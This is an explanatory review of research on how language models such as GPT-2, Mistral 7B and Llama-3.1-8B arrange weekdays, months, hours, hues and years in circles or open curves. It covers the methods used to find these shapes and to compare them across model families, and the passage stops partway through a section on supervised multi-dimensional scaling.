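# Circular representations of days, months and other cyclic concepts across language model families

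## What does it mean for a language model to place the weekdays on a circle?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one piece at a time. Inside it, every word becomes a long list of numbers, which gives the position of a point in a space with one dimension per number. In many models, the seven points for the days of the week lie around a closed loop in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The twelve months form a similar loop. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported such circles in OpenAI's GPT-2 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Models from other developers have them too, even though each company trains its models separately and none deliberately builds in the circle.

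### How a word becomes a point

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models. Weekday names are easier to work with. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) report in *Spokes, not a Ring* that each is a single token in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, so "Monday" occupies just one position in the text.

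Each token starts as a fixed list of numbers and then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer changes these numbers by adding values computed from the token and the tokens before it. A token's list after a given layer is called an activation. In "On Monday, she missed her train", the word "Monday" therefore has a separate activation at each layer, and these activations would be different if other words came before it. To get a single point per day, Gupta and colleagues put all seven names into the same 20 sentence templates and averaged the activations for each name.

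Activations carry information in their positions relative to each other, while the individual numbers in each one mean very little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that nothing in the running list of numbers that the layers share singles out one axis over another. Researchers have two standard ways to study these relative positions.

One is the Gram matrix, a table of the inner products between all pairs of points. The inner product of two points is found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. It is large and positive when the points lie in the same direction from the centre, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The table for the weekdays has seven rows and seven columns, and it determines every distance and angle among the days. If two models have the same table, their arrangements of the weekdays differ at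 most by a rotation or a reflection.

The other is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points vary most. The points can then be plotted on a plane defined by any two of those directions, and the researcher chooses which two. Engels and colleagues usually found the circle in the second and third components, because the first tracked a kind of overall intensity, and they picked the components that showed the circle most clearly. A striking plot is therefore weaker evidence than it looks until one knows how much of the variation the chosen plane captures.

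Word embeddings are an older and much simpler way to turn words into points. A method such as word2vec learns one vector for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. It has no layers to adjust that vector to context, so "Monday" has the same vector in every sentence. This is a problem for the months because "May" shares its vector with the verb "may". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports 19,115 occurrences of "may" in a sample of Wikipedia, about six times the count for any other month. A filter meant to keep only the month left 3,129.

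### Seven points in order, and seven points in none

The ideal weekday circle is easy to write down. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and put day d at

(cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7).

The seven points are the corners of a regular heptagon on a circle of radius one. Each step forward in the week is a turn of 51.4°, including the step from Sunday to Monday. Two days are at most three steps apart, because going four steps forward leads to the same day as going three steps back.

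The natural contrast to a circle is an arrangement in which every day is equally far from every other. Seven such points need six dimensions, where they form the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. The following numbers compare the two shapes, both scaled so that every point lies at distance one from the centre.

| Steps apart | Distance on the circle | Inner product on the circle | Distance when equidistant | Inner product when equidistant |
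|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.53 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 1.56 | −0.22 | 1.53 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 1.95 | −0.90 | 1.53 | −0.17 |

When the weekdays lie on a circle, days that are closer together in the week are also closer together on the circle. A model could also tell the seven days apart perfectly well if their points were all equidistant, but the distances would not reflect the order of the week, and swapping any two names would leave the shape unchanged. PCA would find no preferred plane in that arrangement, because the points vary equally in all six directions and any plane through the centre holds a third of the variation. Engels and colleagues give dog breeds as an example of a concept that might suit the equidistant arrangement.

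A network can learn the twelve months without arranging them in a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress a record of which words appear in a passage into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. When the layer was narrower, the months formed an ordered ring. When it was wider, their vectors came closer to being mutually perpendicular, which for vectors of similar length means equidistant.

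### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who says that a model "has a weekday circle" may mean that its representations of the weekdays are in calendar order, that they are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane, or that the model uses their angles. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and papers sometimes conflate them.

The weakest sense in which a model can place the weekdays on a circle is that their points follow calendar order around a loop. Ignoring starting point and direction, seven points can be arranged around a loop in 360 orders, so a random order would match the calendar about once in 360 tries. For the months, it would match about once in 20 million. Gupta and colleagues looked for the shortest closed route through their seven mean points and found that it visits the days in calendar order in every case they fitted. They measured distance in the full space,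 so the result doesn't depend on the choice of a plane.

A loop can have the days in the right order without being evenly spaced or lying in a plane. Even spacing in a plane is a stronger claim, and it holds only roughly. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found neighbouring days between 44° and 60° apart, where even spacing would put them 51.4° apart. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* derives vectors for the months from their co-occurrence alone, and the plain circle occupies the first two principal components, with strengths of 2.17 and 1.59. The next two components, in which the points go round twice per year, still have strengths of 0.88 and 0.76, so the circle is the largest part of the shape but a good deal of it lies outside the circle's plane.

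"Circle" here means an arrangement of seven or twelve points, and neither claim is about the gaps between them. Gupta and colleagues argue that a position halfway between Monday and Tuesday does not represent anything.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the angle, meaning that the position of "Monday" on the circle affects what the model goes on to compute. Researchers need more than distance measurements to test this claim.

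A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that someone trains to read a value out of activations. Engels and colleagues trained one to turn the activation at a weekday's name into that day's ideal coordinates on a circle, (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7). A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique, notes that what else one can infer "is less obvious". Seven equidistant points span six dimensions, so some linear function will map them to a perfect heptagon in any order. A probe can therefore fit all seven days even if the model doesn't arrange them in a circle. To avoid overfitting, Engels and colleagues gave their probe only the first five principal components, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Finding the circle with PCA is better evidence that the activations form one, because PCA doesn't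 use the order of the days.

To test whether a model uses the circle, researchers change an activation partway through a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. For the prompt "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues would move the activation at "Monday" to another day's place on the circle, such as Thursday's, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. If the model computes its answer from that position, the answer should shift from Wednesday towards Saturday. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this intervention had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation. The researchers also moved the point off the circle, both inward and outward, and the pattern of Mistral's answers suggested that the angle encodes the day.

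That is good evidence that the angle matters as an input, but not yet that the model finds the answer by rotating around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, which has clear circles for weekdays and months, answers "six months after August" by ordinary addition, computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. A model can thus satisfy the claims about order and spacing while doing its arithmetic in another way.

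### Two explanations for the agreement

Shared text statistics could explain why models from different companies arrive at the same shape. All of these models learn from human writing, in which January appears near February more often than near August. If a model's geometry reflects how often words appear together, models trained on similar text will form similar circles, however they later use them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circle mathematically from such counts and conclude that "task-agnostic and architecture-agnostic principles" largely govern the geometry.

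The other answer is shared task use, meaning that models learn the circle because modular addition requires it. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, so two days after Saturday is Monday. On an evenly spaced circle, "two days later" is a turn of 102.9° from any starting day, even when the count passes the end of the week. Points that are all the same distance from one another don't provide this shortcut. A calculation can produce a circle without word statistics. Prieto and colleagues point to small networks trained only on modular addition, which arrange numbers in circles even though no pair of numbers in their data occurs together more often than any other.

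"Task use" here means calculating with the cycle, such as working out dates. It excludes next-token prediction, a task that all of these language models share. Including it would erase the distinction between the two explanations, since word statistics shape a model by helping it predict. The explanations still overlap a little, because ordinary text contains sentences whose next word depends on a date calculation, so both word statistics and the need to calculate shape a language model during training.

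The two can also both be true. A model might inherit a circle from text and later use it, and different models might learn the same shape in different ways. Something like this happens with numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models from which a linear probe could recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. Some models learned this structure from general text, and others learned it from addition problems alone, with numbers long enough to span several tokens.

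Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 models from six families on general vocabulary. They found that the models share the relations between words, and report that co-occurrence statistics do not fully account for this. Their result is not specific to days or months, whose statistics are unusually regular, but it is a reason not to assume that co-occurrence explains every similarity between models.

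The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for a language model that cannot do date arithmetic. Such a model should still have circles if they come from text statistics, but not if they come only from calculating with the cycle. GPT-2 is such a model, or close to one. Engels and colleagues found weekday and month circles in it, yet it answered only 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems correctly. Giving the same answer every time would have scored 7 and 12. This favours text statistics but is not decisive, because the problems were prompts of the form "Four months from January is". GPT-2 may still step through the calendar in more familiar settings, such as continuing a list of days.

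A word embedding is the cleaner case because it is a lookup table that calculates nothing, trained only to reflect which words occur together. The text-statistics explanation predicts a circle there, including its proportions, while the task explanation predicts none. Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, which rules out the strict version of the task explanation, that only calculation can produce the shape. A weaker version is still possible, in which a model that does calculate with dates preserves the inherited circle through that calculation, or makes it more even than the text alone would.

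## Which models and which cyclic concepts show circles?

In a paper posted in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B while investigating whether language models hold any concepts that need two or more dimensions. Much earlier work had assumed that each concept has its own single direction, and that an activation lies further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present.

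### A search that did not use the calendar

An activation mixes many pieces of information, so the researchers needed a way to take it apart. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns a dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, the d's are the dictionary vectors, and the weights w are never negative. Training favours a close match to x and penalises non-zero weights, so only a small share of the vectors is active for any one token. Mistral 7B's activations have 4,096 numbers, and its dictionary had 65,536 vectors.

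Engels and colleagues argued that a dictionary of single directions can find circles because of the penalty on active vectors. Two vectors are enough to span a circle's plane, but both would have to be active together. The penalty is lower with many vectors spread around the circle, because each day then needs only the nearest ones. Neighbouring vectors point in similar directions, which makes them easy to group. The researchers tried this on artificial data made of two circles in separate planes and recovered both almost exactly.

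On the real models, they first grouped the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors scaled to length one. This gave 1,000 clusters from about 25,000 vectors at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, and roughly 2,700 clusters at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its vectors alone and dropped every token for which none of those vectors was active. They then ran PCA on these partial activations and looked at the plots, about 500 for GPT-2 and 2,000 for Mistral.

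In GPT-2 small, one cluster contained the days of the week, another the months and a third the years of the twentieth century, each in order around what looked like a circle. Mistral 7B also had loops of days and months, which included a "weekend" group between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. Like PCA, the clustering did not use calendar order.

The first principal component mostly measured intensity, or how strongly a token activates the cluster. Tokens that activate it more strongly lie further out, so the points form a rough cone. Plotting the second and third components shows the cone along its axis, and in this view the days form a ring.

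Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, scaled every point in the same Mistral clusters to length one and plotted three components instead of two. The loops of days and months weave up and down through the third dimension, which the two-component plot does not show.

### Could the circles be simpler features in disguise?

Anyone who looks through hundreds of plots will find some striking shapes, so Engels and colleagues also scored the GPT-2 clusters with two statistical tests. Both tests measure whether a two-dimensional cloud of points could be a combination of simpler features. If it could not, the researchers call the feature "irreducible".

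The separability test checks whether a feature can be split into features that are independent of each other. The paper's example is latitude and longitude, which often occur together even though knowing one tells you little about the other. A position on a map may therefore be just two one-dimensional features. On a circle, knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values. The researchers rotated the axes through 1,000 angles, measured the mutual information between the coordinates (how much knowing one tells you about the other) at each angle, and recorded the lowest value. If that value is high, no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent.

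The mixture test checks for features that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. Every dog that isn't a poodle has a value near zero on the poodle axis, so a large share of the points falls in a narrow strip. The researchers searched for the strip that held the most points. A weekday circle does well on this test because the seven days form the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can pass through at most two of them.

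The weekdays ranked 9th among the 1,000 clusters when the two scores were combined, the years 15th and the months 28th. This is good evidence that these clusters are unusual, but the tests do not specifically detect circles. A cluster for the word "such" also ranked near the top, and the months fell to 105th when the scores were combined differently.

Engels and colleagues found few other shapes that they could interpret, and they were unsure whether models have few of them or the method misses them. Later work suggests that the method could miss some. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took three concepts that they already knew had an ordered shape in Llama-3.1-8B (colours, days and temperatures) and picked the three most relevant dictionary vectors for each. Cosine similarity failed to sort the nine vectors by concept, but statistics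 on which vectors were active together separated them well. This was a small test on one model, but a search based on cosine similarity that finds no circle for a concept is still only weak evidence that the model lacks one.

### Prompts written to bring out the circle

Engels and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B more directly. They wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" for every combination of day and number, did the same for months, and ran PCA on the activations at the name of the day or month. The first two components showed a circle at many layers but not all. The plots for Mistral 7B were similar.

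The prompts differ only in the number and the day, so PCA shows how the days are arranged with little interference from other differences. Unlike the autoencoder search, however, this method requires the researcher to choose the concept beforehand, and a circle it finds might appear only when the model is doing date arithmetic. The number comes before the day in the prompt, so it also affects the day's representation and accounts for much of the straight-line structure in the plots.

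In Mistral, Engels and colleagues projected the layer 8 activations from the arithmetic prompts onto the plane they had found with the autoencoder, and the weekdays formed a clear circle there too.

The weekday ring probably does not depend on arithmetic prompts. Gupta and colleagues used sentence templates that require no calculation, and the ring still appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. For Llama, they also collected 49,678 short excerpts of web text, each ending in a weekday. Individual occurrences of each day were widely scattered, but the averages for the seven days again lay around a ring.

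Feucht and colleagues added the hours of the day to the concepts tested. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "It is currently 13:00. What time will it be in four hours?" and, like Engels and colleagues, trained circular probes on the first five principal components. The probes recovered circles for weekdays, months and 24-hour times at the token that names the starting value, across the model's layers. The result for hours is the most convincing evidence of shape, because a linear function of five numbers has much less freedom to place 24 points on a circle than seven.

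With so few days, it also helps to test a probe on a value left out of its training, such as by fitting it on six days of the week and testing it on the seventh. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) did this with input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The paper, which works with models including OLMo and Phi, reports high accuracy for ordered concepts in every model evaluated. However, the probe is built from sine and cosine waves, so its success shows that a circular description fits, but not whether another shape would fit as well.

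### Colours and dates of the year

Hue is a cyclic concept outside the calendar. A colour wheel runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Modell and colleagues looked for this loop in an OpenAI text embedding model, which turns a passage into a single vector of 3,072 numbers for uses such as search. They inserted colour names from an online survey into a fixed sentence and reduced the resulting vectors to three principal components. The colours formed a rough loop in colour-wheel order.

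They had first removed weakly saturated and very bright colours, along with some outliers. This is reasonable because grey has no hue, but it probably helped keep the middle of the loop empty.

The same model produced a loop for the dates from "1st January" to "31st December". To measure how regular the loop was, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours and took the shortest path along the links as the distance between two dates. These distances correlated at 0.97 with distances around an ideal circle of 365 days. But every date contains the name of a month, so a circle of months would account for much of that correlation by itself. They judged an even circle only "weakly plausible" for the colours.

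Bhalla and colleagues found a loop of hues in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model about 900 prompts stating that a hex code, the six-character label that web pages use for a colour, "is for the color", and read the layer 19 activation at the last token. The points lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. The prompts contained no colour names, so the model must have derived something about the hue from the code. The evidence for the loop is a PCA plot, with no measure of how evenly the hues are spaced.

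A larger study of colour doesn't settle whether such loops are common. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) examined six models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, including one that also takes images. They compared distances between colour descriptions in each model with distances in CIELAB, a colour space where distance is designed to reflect how different two colours look to people. The match was weak. In samples of 122 English descriptions, the five text-only models' scores peaked between 0.20 and 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match, and fell towards the last layer.

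A model could score low here and still have a hue circle, because CIE–LAB also includes lightness and saturation, which the model could represent differently while ordering the hues correctly. In the study's best result, a linear probe on Mistral 7B separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy at layer 6, but it could do that just as well if the colours formed a line or two clusters. Loyola and colleagues did not test whether the hues form a closed loop.

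### Years form an open curve

Years have an order but do not repeat. If models also placed years on a closed loop, the circles for days and months would be weak evidence that models represent cycles, because any ordered list might produce a circle.

Engels and colleagues described the years in GPT-2 small as circular, like the days and months. Modell and colleagues reanalysed the same activations in three dimensions and found a bending curve that they treat as open, with 1900 at one end and 1999 at the other. An open curve can easily look like a ring in a two-component plot, so such a plot is not enough to show that a loop closes. The test for a closed loop is whether the last value is about as close to the first as other neighbours are to each other. Weekdays pass this test in Llama-3.1-8B, where the angle between Sunday and Monday is in the same range as those between other neighbouring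 days.

The years are in nearly perfect order along GPT-2's curve. Modell and colleagues ranked them by their distance along it from 1900, and the ranking had a Spearman correlation of over 0.99 with the true order (0.97 on Kendall's stricter measure). The spacing is uneven, with recent years further apart. Distances along the curve fit much better when each year is placed at log(2019 − year) instead of on a plain scale, with a correlation of 0.99 (GPT-2 was released in 2019). On the logarithmic scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers adopted this scale after the plain one had failed, so it is best read as a good description of this one curve.

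Other models also have open curves for years. Karkada and colleagues describe historical years as a smooth one-dimensional curve, but months as a circle. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) fits a curve for time at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The method models time as a line with two ends from the start, so the result illustrates the open shape more than it tests it.

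Bhalla and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B's representation of years as a helix, a curve that winds around as it moves forward. Many of their dictionary vectors were active for one year in every ten, depending on its last digit. A concept that does not loop back to its start can apparently still contain a smaller cycle.

### The inventory and its gaps

Researchers have reported the following loops, along with open curves for years.

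| Model | Concept | Method | Layer or token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Weekdays, months | Autoencoder clusters, then PCA | Layer 7 | Engels and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | Weekdays, months | Autoencoder clusters, then PCA | Layer 8 | Engels and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Weekdays, months | PCA on date-arithmetic prompts | Many layers, at the day or month | Engels and colleagues |
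| Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-2 XL | Weekdays | Shortest route through the seven averages | Layer 2 and others, at the day | Gupta and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weekdays, months, hours | Circular probe on five components | Across layers, at the starting value | Feucht and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weekdays, hues | PCA | Layer 19, last token | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | Months | Comparison with a prediction from word statistics | At the month | Karkada and colleagues |
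| OpenAI text embedding model | Dates of the year, hues | PCA and path lengths | One vector per text | Modell and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | Years 1900–1999 (open) | Autoencoder cluster, path lengths | Layer 7 | Modell and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Years (open, helix) | PCA | Layer 19, last token | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | Release years 1950–2020 (open) | Fitted curve | Layer 16, last token | Modell |

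The evidence for circles is strongest for weekdays. Several research groups, using several methods, have found weekday circles in Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 models. The evidence for months is nearly as strong. Researchers have also compared Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with one another. The evidence is weaker for hours, which Feucht and colleagues tested in a single model, and for hues, where the two reported loops come from very different kinds of prompt.

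Engels, Gupta, Feucht, Bhalla and their colleagues found circles in language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The largest current models have many times more of these parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. None of the four groups studied a mixture-of-experts model, a common design for very large models in which each token passes through only part of the network. Outside researchers generally cannot obtain the activations of the leading commercial models, so a search for circles in them would depend on the companies that own them.

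The range of concepts studied is also narrow, and Feucht and colleagues note that many cyclic structures remain unexplored. Compass directions and the notes of the musical scale would be useful additions, because people rarely write about them the way they write about dates.

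## How can circles in two different models be compared?

If a Llama model and a Gemma model both have a weekday circle, the two circles may have the same shape or may have little in common beyond being roughly round. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of similarity. The simplest measure, comparing the activations number by number, does not work.

### Why the raw numbers do not line up

Gemma 2 2B holds 2,304 numbers for each token and Mistral 7B holds 4,096, so one model's vector for "Monday" cannot be subtracted from the other's. Two models of equal width would not line up either, because a model's whole internal space can be rotated without changing its output. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on shrinking language models, proves this. Each block of the network multiplies the activation by one matrix on the way in and another on the way out. Changing the first matrix to undo the rotation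 and the second to reapply it leaves the block's calculation intact. Between blocks, models such as Llama rescale the activation according to its length, which a rotation does not change. GPT-2 also subtracts the average of the coordinates at this step, which singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that moving this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices removes the obstacle to rotation.

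A fair measure of similarity must not depend on how either space is rotated or reflected. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) argues that it should also ignore overall scale, but not stretching along particular directions. The paper proves that a measure which ignores every invertible linear change gives the same score to all representations with at least as many dimensions as data points, provided the points are linearly independent. Such a measure would give seven weekdays in thousands of dimensions the same score whether they formed a slightly noisy heptagon or were all equidistant.

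### Measures from coarse to fine

The coarsest measure is cyclic order, meaning whether the shortest closed route through each model's points visits the days in the same order. There are n! ways to order n values, but n of them differ only in the starting point, and direction does not matter, so the number of distinct loops is

(n − 1)!/2.

The formula gives 360 possible orders for the weekdays and roughly 20 million for the months, but only 3 for the seasons, so a match on the seasons is almost no evidence. Repeating the test at many layers adds less evidence than it seems to, because each layer mostly adds to what the previous one passed on. Gupta and colleagues found calendar order at every layer from 2 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B, but these are not 27 independent successes. Order also doesn't measure the spacing between points.

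Comparing all the pairwise distances brings the spacing in. Seven days have 21 pairs and twelve months have 66. The usual version, representational similarity analysis, ranks the distances in each model and correlates the ranks:

ρ = corr(rank Dᴬᵢⱼ, rank Dᴮᵢⱼ), over all pairs i < j.

Here Dᴬᵢⱼ is the distance between days i and j in model A. One can also correlate the distances themselves, or the entries of the two Gram matrices. Loyola and colleagues used the rank version for colours. Ranks record only which pairs are further apart than others, so a ring can be noticeably uneven without changing the score.

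Procrustes alignment rotates one set of points onto the other and measures what is left. Let X and Y be the two models' points, one row per day, each shifted so that the average point is at zero. The distance is

d = min ‖X − YQ‖,

where Q runs over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes this as the ordinary distance that remains once rotations and reflections are gone. For models of different widths, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, suggest padding the narrower one with zeros or reducing both with PCA. Seven centred points span at most six dimensions, so six components lose nothing. To remove the effect of scale, one reports the cosine instead:

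cos θ = max ⟨X, YQ⟩ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖).

The brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add". A score of 1 means identical shapes. The score pools all the points, so it can be high even when one of the seven days is badly placed.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ directly:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives most weight to the directions along which the points vary most. Its main problem is that small samples can score highly even when they are unrelated. Random points in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart, so two unrelated sets have similar Gram matrices. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports scores approaching 1 for unrelated random data when dimensions far outnumber samples. For seven random points in 4,096 dimensions, the expected score is about 0.998. *The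 Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) therefore uses a debiased version, which leaves out each point's inner product with itself and can fall below zero.

The finest description splits the shape into harmonics. If x_d is the point for day d, numbered from 0, then

c_k = (1/n) Σ_d x_d e^(−2πikd/n)

measures how much of the arrangement goes round k times per cycle. For k below n/2, the share of variance in harmonic k is

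(‖c_k‖² + ‖c_(n−k)‖²) / (‖c_1‖² + … + ‖c_(n−1)‖²).

Points spaced evenly around a circle have all their variance in the first harmonic, while seven equidistant points have a third in each of the three harmonics. The share of variance in each harmonic therefore distinguishes these two shapes, whereas a high CKA between two models does not show which shape they have. For n points in any shape, shuffling the labels gives the first harmonic an average share of 2/(n − 1), which is 33% for weekdays and 18% for months. Karkada and colleagues prove that these harmonics are the principal components of word embeddings when co-occurrence depends only on the number of steps between two words in the cycle. The shares do not show where on the circle an irregularity lies, so two models can have equal shares even if different days are out of place.

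### A worked comparison of two rings

Suppose Ring A has seven equal gaps of 51.4°. Ring B has gaps of 45°, 45°, 50°, 50°, 55°, 55° and 60°, in order from Monday–Tuesday to Sunday–Monday. Ring B is about as uneven as the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B.

With both Mondays at 0°, every other day in Ring B is behind the same day in Ring A, by up to 15.7° on Friday. The lag averages 10° over all seven days, and the best rotation turns Ring B forward by that amount. The remaining differences from Monday to Sunday are 10.0°, 3.6°, −2.9°, −4.3°, −5.7°, −2.1° and 1.4°. Their mean cosine is 0.996, even though Ring B's largest gap between adjacent days is a third wider than its smallest.

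| Measure | Ring A against Ring B |
|---|---|
| Cyclic order | Same |
| Correlation of distances | 0.987 |
| Rank correlation of distances | 0.945 |
| Procrustes cosine, with each ring centred on its mean | 0.998 |
| CKA | 0.995 |
| Share in the first harmonic | 100% for A, 99.6% for B |

The rank correlation is lower only because Ring A has three different distances, and the resulting ties limit the score. In Ring B, every one-step distance is shorter than every two-step distance, and every two-step distance is shorter than every three-step distance, so the agreement is as good as it can be. The CKA of 0.995 is below the 0.998 expected from unrelated random points in 4,096 dimensions.

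These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose one in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*: shuffle the labels of one model many times and check how often the shuffled score matches the real one. When they applied this test to earlier evidence that neural networks become more alike as they get larger, most of the trend in global measures such as CKA disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

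For calendar circles, though, shuffled labels are too weak a baseline. Shuffling brings the mean cosine below 0.5 on average, so any two roughly even circles in calendar order will pass the test. The test also can't give very strong evidence for weekdays, because 14 of the 5,040 possible shuffles only rotate or reverse the week, which keeps the p-value from falling below 1 in 360.

A fairer baseline keeps the days in order and randomises the gaps between them. If the gaps come from seven points dropped at random on a circle, the mean cosine with Ring A averages about 0.82. Ring B's 0.996 is well above that, so its days are close to evenly spaced. However, the score does not measure whether two models share the same irregularities, such as which days sit close together, because putting Ring B's seven gaps in a random order gives an average of 0.997 against Ring A. For two uneven rings, it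 is better to compare the gaps themselves, Monday–Tuesday with Monday–Tuesday and so on.

### What a comparison must hold fixed

**Token position.** In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that the ring shrinks to roughly a tenth of its radius at tokens after the weekday. Feucht and colleagues found a circle at the token naming the starting month, and circular representations again in late layers, after the model has done the addition. Comparing the starting-month circle in one model with the late-layer representations in another would confuse an input to the addition with its result.

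Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers match layers by relative depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of the total. Gupta and colleagues read activations seven-eighths of the way through, at layer 28 in Llama and layer 42 in GPT-2 XL. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers instead can inflate the score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 possible pairs, and Gröger and colleagues show that the highest score rises with the number of pairs even for unrelated data. A study that searches therefore has to repeat the search in its baseline.

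Earlier words in a prompt shift the points for all seven days together. In web text, Gupta and colleagues found that the points for a single day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius. When they put all seven days into each excerpt and subtracted the excerpt's average, the scatter fell to 0.23.

The question in the prompt also affects the shape. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences about people and dates. At the end of the prompt, the dates formed a circle when the question was who did something first, and clusters when it was who did it in a given season.

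Tokenisation can affect the activations being compared. Gemma 2 2B splits numbers into single digits, and Karkada and colleagues found that it gives similar activations to years such as 1735 and 1835, which share their last digits. In their work on US states, the first component mainly separated two-token names from the rest. Clock times have a similar problem because the last token of "19:37" covers only the minutes.

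### Circles that come from the fitting

A linear probe can place the seven days on a perfect circle even when the model does not, which makes probes unreliable for comparing models. Probes fitted to two unrelated models can both produce perfect heptagons, which then match perfectly on every measure above only because the probes were fitted to the same target. Restricting the probe to five principal components helps little with the averages for the seven days, because it leaves only one constraint on each coordinate, compared with 18 for the 24 hours.

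Testing the probe on a day left out of its training helps guard against a probe that has merely memorised seven positions. If the days form a ring in a plane, the other six determine the plane and the probe places the seventh about where it should be. If the days are all equidistant from one another, the prediction lands near the centre. Holding out sentences is a weaker test, because "Monday" in a new sentence resembles "Monday" in the training sentences, so a probe that has memorised the positions will still do well.

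The other guard against overfitting is to refit the probe with shuffled labels. Tiblias and colleagues did this for dates and clock times, scoring each fit by its stress, a normalised error in the distances between held-out examples. For dates, shuffling multiplied the error by about 2.5 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5 in Gemma 2 2B and 8 in Qwen2.5-3B. For clock times, the error rose by only 25% in Llama and 7% in Qwen. It rose by 60% in Gemma, but the best-fitting shape in that model was a semicircle. The circle of dates is clearly not just a product of overfitting, but the evidence for a circle of clock times is weak.

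Even for dates, this control does not rule out a probe that scores well by memorising a place for each month, because the held-out sentences contain months that also appear in training. A stricter control would shuffle whole months, for example by giving every January sentence June's place. A probe would fit the scrambled order as well as the real one if the months' representations were equidistant, but worse if they lay on a circle.

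## How closely do the circles match across model families?

In the widest test so far, Tiblias and colleagues fitted the same seven shapes to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. A closed loop was the best fit for dates of the year in all of them. This test compared each model with ideal shapes, not with other models. No published study appears to have rotated one family's calendar circle onto another's and measured the remaining difference. The evidence on how closely the circles match is therefore indirect, consisting of the shared best-fitting shape and a few scattered observations about the details.

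### Fitting a model to a supplied shape

The method, supervised multi-dimensional scaling, starts from a shape that the researcher proposes. Each date gets a label y, from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December, and a formula gives the distance that two dates should have if the shape is right. For a circle of radius one, this is the straight-line distance between two points on it:

d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|.

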